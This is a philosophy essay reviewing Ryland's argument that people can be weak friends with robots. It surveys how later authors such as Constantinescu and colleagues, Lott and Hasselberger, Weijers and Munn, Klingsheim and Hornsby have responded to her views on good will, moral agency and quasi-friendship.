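Ryland's last and most optimistic suggestion is that befriending robots could make people more tolerant of other humans, by setting a precedent for accepting those who are different from us on their own terms rather than those of an ideal friend. She presents this as arguable and offers no evidence for it.

The idea that befriending robots could make people more tolerant has some appeal, since friendship with someone unlike themselves sometimes changes people this way. But this presumably works because the other person has opinions and habits that take getting used to. A social robot is made of different materials from us, but its designers have usually tried to make it agreeable, so getting on with it requires little tolerance. It is also hard to see what accepting a robot "on its own terms" would mean if its owner or manufacturer can change how it behaves.

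Ryland expects habits learned with robots to carry over to people here, although when she discusses neglect she treats friendships with robots and with humans as separate enough that one need not affect the other. Both could be true, but if good habits can carry over, so can bad ones, including the impatience that the over-indulged children Sharkey and Sharkey describe might learn.

The available evidence gives Ryland little support. Prescott and Robillard note that researchers have widely tried out robots for teaching autistic children social skills such as eye contact and turn-taking, but a person can have these skills without being tolerant. Guingrich and Graziano describe an experiment by Kim and McGill (2023) in which people watched a video of a robot either dancing or moving objects. Those who saw it dance, which made it seem more human, were afterwards more willing to condone inhumane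 treatment of service workers. This is the opposite of the effect Ryland hopes for, but it hardly refutes her, because watching a short video is very different from having a friend.

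## How other philosophers have cited and answered the paper

The philosophers Ryland discusses noticed her paper quickly. In November 2021 John Danaher, whose conditions for friendship she criticises, interviewed her for his podcast. The episode, *Robot Friendship and Hatred*, covered the degrees-of-friendship view, criticisms of friendship with robots, and her work on hating robots. Danaher and Sven Nyholm later put her paper on the reading list for their joint episode, *Machines as colleagues, friends and lovers*. Written responses have mostly been brief, and probably the most direct criticism is in a footnote. Some of the work that most supports or weakens her view does not mention the paper.

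Clocksin (2023), in *Guidelines for Computational Modeling of Friendship*, cites Ryland once, alongside Danaher, and does not argue with either. He classes both under human–robot relationships, which he defines as relationships that the person does not experience as having the same quality as one with a human. This definition only partly fits Ryland's view, because she puts a robot on the same scale of friendship as Bill, her work friend.

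Someone could refine Ryland's scale using Clocksin's guidelines for simulating friendship. In these, each simulated agent holds its values and interests to a degree between 0 and 1, and one friend can feel more affection than the other. Ryland gives each friendship a single overall strength, so she can't describe one that matters much more to one party, as friendships with robots presumably often would.

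### Keeping Aristotle's standard

Constantinescu and colleagues use Ryland's list of conditions but reject her conclusion. They count her among those who find Aristotle's account of friendship too demanding, but they keep that account because virtue ethics has proved useful elsewhere in the ethics of machines and because they think newer accounts of friendship do not yet give sufficient grounds for abandoning it. Neither reason is a reply to Ryland's argument. A framework can be helpful on moral responsibility without defining friendship correctly, and they do not discuss Bill, May or Sam, the friends who are her main evidence that friendship comes in degrees.

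Constantinescu and colleagues base their own case against robot friends on moral agency rather than a list of conditions. They argue that virtue friendship holds between good people, and that only a moral agent can be good. A moral agent acts freely, knows the circumstances and deliberates before acting, and so can deserve praise or blame. Since robots do none of this, they cannot be virtue friends, however well they do on shared activities or empathy. Ryland could accept this about present robots with little damage to her view, because she claims only that they can be weak friends. The objection would threaten her view if every kind of friendship required moral agency, but the example of children suggests that it does not. Constantinescu and colleagues say that children are not yet moral agents, but still accept that they form friendships of pleasure and utility.

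They are more optimistic about children's relationships with robots than about adults'. They think an adult who is kind to a robot as if it were a true friend shows a lack of practical wisdom, because robots are not appropriate targets for kindness, whereas a child who does the same is still learning to be kind. They compare the robot to a stuffed toy or an imaginary companion, which 65% of seven-year-olds in one study had had at some point, apparently without harm. In their view, a child who wants a robot for a friend is proposing a game of friendship, and playing it exercises affection and the ability to imagine other points of view.

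They attach several conditions to this. The robot should tell the child what it can and cannot do, and designers should not make it return affection as a true friend would. Companies should not market it as a substitute for friends, and adults such as parents and manufacturers must take responsibility for any harm. Telling the child may achieve less than they hope because, by their own account, explaining to children that robots are mere mechanisms has little effect on whether children think robots have minds.

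Constantinescu and colleagues also quote with approval Ryland's suggestion that befriending robots could make people more tolerant of each other. They add no evidence for it, but they show that the suggestion does not depend on her theory, since they think a child could benefit from playing at friendship with something that is not a true friend.

### Whether a person can wish a robot well

Lott and Hasselberger describe Ryland's view inconsistently. Early on, they list her among authors who accept that bonds with machines may be one-sided and still call them genuine love or affection. This is wrong about Ryland, who does not count one-sided good will as friendship, though it is a fair description of Jecker, who in a later paper defends an "e-friendship" in which affection runs only from the person to the robot. Lott and Hasselberger describe Ryland correctly in a later footnote, where they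 quote her requirement of mutual good will and argue that robot friendships do not meet it.

They make the familiar complaint that a robot's safe design does not show that it cares about anyone. Their more original objection is that Ryland worries only about the robot's good will and takes the human's for granted. They argue that people cannot have the right kind of good will towards an AI system if they understand what it is:

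1. Being someone's friend involves caring about their good for their own sake.
2. It makes sense to care about a thing in this way only if it has a good of its own.
3. AI companions are tools, and tools have no good of their own.
4. So nobody can sensibly be a friend to an AI companion.

Lott and Hasselberger compare a rock, a car and a camel to explain what it is for something to have a good of its own. Nothing is good or bad for a rock. Sand in the fuel line is bad for a car, but only because people have a use for cars that run. Cyanide is bad for a camel regardless of what people want from camels, because the camel's own organs and activities serve to keep it alive and well.

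They claim that someone who knows a chatbot has no good of its own cannot care about it for its own sake, not just that doing so would be unwise. If a man says he is terrified of a water bottle but sees nothing dangerous about it, his heart may be racing, but it is doubtful that he is afraid in the ordinary sense. Similarly, a person can be fond of a chatbot and miss it without caring about it for its own sake. If this is right, the person does not meet the human half of Ryland's threshold, however warmly they feel, and making the robot friendlier would not change that.

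A defender of AI friendship might say that people befriend the character, not the software, and that a character's life can go well or badly. Lott and Hasselberger reply with Lamentbot, an imaginary chatbot that plays a person in despair so that therapists can practise on it. A virus that made Lamentbot happy would improve the character's life but make the chatbot useless for practice. They conclude that the character, like the software, is a tool, because its designers shape it to serve human needs. The example shows that the character's good differs from the software's, but it doesn't follow that the character has no good of its own. They give a better answer in a footnote, where they say that a fictional character's good is itself only fictional. Readers can grieve for a character in a novel, for example, even though no real person's life has gone badly.

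The claim that AI companions have no good of their own is strongest for present machines. Lott and Hasselberger accept that people can breed dogs to be companions without turning them into mere tools, because dogs are living beings. So something made for a purpose can still have a good of its own. If a robot could suffer, most people would say that its life could go badly, whether or not it was biologically alive. But Lott and Hasselberger restrict their argument to existing AI systems, and Ryland wants to show that friendship with existing robots is possible. Unless Pepper has feelings or interests that nobody has yet found, their objection to her view is serious.

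Ryland could reply that Lott and Hasselberger ask too much of a weak friendship, and that good will towards a robot need only mean not wanting to harm or exploit it. But by that definition, most people also have good will towards ordinary objects such as staplers. Lott and Hasselberger also allow for weak friendships, since they say that care can be real even when it is faint and conditional, as it often is between co-workers. Bill therefore passes their test but Pepper fails it, so Ryland can no longer use the comparison between them to show that a robot can be like a work friend.

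Someone could avoid the objection by dropping the requirement that the human have good will. *The Illusion of Friendship* (2026) describes an Epicurean view on which a friend is someone whose presence reduces fear and increases well-being, and reciprocity may not be strictly necessary. A user could then consider a chatbot a friend without wishing it well. Ryland cannot accept this, because good will is the one condition she keeps. The paper itself treats the resulting impression of friendship as an illusion.

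### Whether a machine can want what is good for someone

Weijers and Munn (2022), in *Human-AI friendship*, offer the best help for the robot's half of the threshold. They cite Ryland's paper on hating robots but not the one on friendship, although their view is close to hers. They reject the common requirement that friends feel certain emotions, such as joy at each other's successes. Instead, they propose that two parties are friends if they have positive intentions towards each other and their interactions are mostly rewarding for both. A relationship without either feature is not a friendship. If it has both, its strength depends on how strong the intentions are, how many rewarding interactions there have been, and how rewarding they were.

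Weijers and Munn combine a threshold with degrees, as Ryland does, but they need no list of optional components. This avoids her problem with counting, because regular enjoyment can make a friendship stronger without adding a component. Their account also excludes people who wish each other well but get nothing from each other's company, such as two humanist colleagues with good will towards everyone who talk about science fiction after several meetings and find the conversations unrewarding. Weijers and Munn would still have to say how to weigh strong intentions against frequent enjoyment. Their account also does not exclude the caring nurse or teacher whom Prvulovich uses against them.

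They define a positive intention as a desire for good things to happen to someone, together with a belief that bringing them about is worthwhile, which rules out indifference. They argue that a machine can meet this definition functionally, by having a state that plays the right role in guiding its behaviour. If designers give an AI system the goal of promoting someone's ends, that goal plays the same role as a human friend's beliefs and desires. They imagine a parenting droid that aims at a child's healthy development and therefore won't always do what the child says, and they say it wants what is best for the child even if it feels no love. They answer the objection that programmed intentions do not count by saying that genes and upbringing have in effect programmed people's preferences too.

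Ryland's footnote on good will needs something like a functional account, because safe programming alone is not good will. On such an account, a robot would have good will towards its owner if it chose its actions for their effect on the owner's welfare and changed them when they weren't helping. The account would also give her a better reason for denying that Alexa shares her interest in dinosaurs. Alexa would presumably talk about tax returns just as readily, so nothing in it plays the role of an interest in dinosaurs.

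But whether a robot has good will would then depend on how it works, and Ryland offers no evidence that Pepper or Buddy works in this way. A robot that followed the same pleasant routines regardless of how its owner was doing would not qualify. Weijers and Munn are also too quick to credit Replika with good will. They suggest that good outcomes for the user may be the chatbot's main or only ultimate goal, and they treat users' ratings as its rewards. But a rating shows that someone liked a reply, not that it did them good, and a chatbot that learned only to please would be unlike the parenting droid.

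Klingsheim (2025), in *Against the Possibility of AI-Human Friendship*, similarly worries that companies will design AI to "hook" users at the expense of other activities and relationships, because they earn more when people use their systems more. Klingsheim's main argument, however, is that present AI systems have no attitudes such as care or good intentions. Klingsheim grants that they have good will "in a sense" because people program them to help. Ryland makes this point in a footnote, mostly in terms of not harming people, but Klingsheim says she builds her case around it.

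Klingsheim thinks that an AI's caring behaviour reflects code, not care, and that friendly behaviour is only evidence of friendship. To support this, Klingsheim describes Ala, who behaves like a perfect friend to Pia, but only because her high social status secures his own. This is a good objection to Danaher, who relies on consistent behaviour. It doesn't damage the functional account, because Ala's goal is status and he would presumably drop Pia if she lost hers. A robot whose goal really was Pia's welfare would not have this fault.

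Philosophers still disagree about whether wishing someone well requires a conscious mind. Weijers and Munn point to people with depersonalisation disorder, who may know that they love their families without feeling it, and to Spock, the unemotional alien in *Star Trek*, who still has best friends. These are good examples against requiring warm feelings, but Spock and the patients are conscious, so neither example shows that something without experiences can wish anyone well. Prvulovich doubts that an intention without consciousness is the kind that people find meaningful in their relationships.

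Prvulovich also thinks that people value a friend's good intentions partly because the friend has singled them out. This objection is directed at Weijers and Munn, who allow general good will towards humanity to count, but it also applies to Ryland, because a robot whose makers programmed it to harm nobody has not singled out its owner. Ryland could answer that associative duties, which include treating friends better than strangers, are one of her optional components. She would then have to accept that Bill, who lacks this component, is a friend even though he may not have singled her out.

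Klingsheim thinks that if machines came to care about people, ownership would spoil the friendship. Anya buys Em, an AI system that grows attached to her, and later decides to sell Em because she wants a new car. The sale seems sinister because Em can form attachments, which is also what makes Em capable of friendship. Ryland can accept the inequality between them, since she treats equality as optional, but the exploitation should trouble her because she says that a relationship is not a friendship if one party wants to exploit the other. By that standard, Anya does not seem to be Em's friend. An owner who would never sell Em might be, so the example does not rule out friendship with every robot that someone has bought.

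Munn and Weijers have since turned to whether friendships with AI would be good. In *Can we be friends with AI?* (2023), they find no good objection in principle, though they allow for practical worries about such friendships becoming widespread. In *Human–AI friendship is possible and can be good* (2025), they reply to the objections that people cannot see AI as a friend, that the parties are unequal, that AI lacks the capacity for friendship, and that AI friends displace more valuable human ones. They mention the experience of emotional support as one benefit. It is a real benefit, but someone could have the same experience with a machine that was not a friend.

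### Playing at friendship

Hornsby says that existing robots fail two conditions for friendship, mutual love and mutual recognition, and therefore classes some people's relationships with them as quasi-friendships. The two conditions correspond roughly to features that Ryland makes optional. Hornsby thinks that people who imagine they are friends with a robot, without believing it, are playing make-believe, much as Constantinescu and colleagues think children do. Hornsby considers people delusional if they have a certain kind of belief that the friendship is real. The two cases raise different ethical concerns.

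Someone who accepts Ryland's view does not fit well under either of Hornsby's descriptions, pretending or deluded. They believe that Pepper is a weak friend, so they are not just pretending. But they may be right about everything Pepper can do and disagree with Hornsby only about what friendship requires. It would be harsh to call their belief a delusion, and Hornsby may not intend to, since only a certain kind of belief counts as one.

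Hornsby thinks quasi-friendships are not inherently bad and may be of significant value to some people, but that they are less valuable than friendships between humans and have no place in an ideal human life. This is a weak objection to Jecker's proposal, because an older person cut off from family and friends by a pandemic is not living an ideal life. If Hornsby is right, a robot could be worth having in those circumstances without being a friend to any degree, so Jecker's proposal does not depend on Ryland's defence of it.
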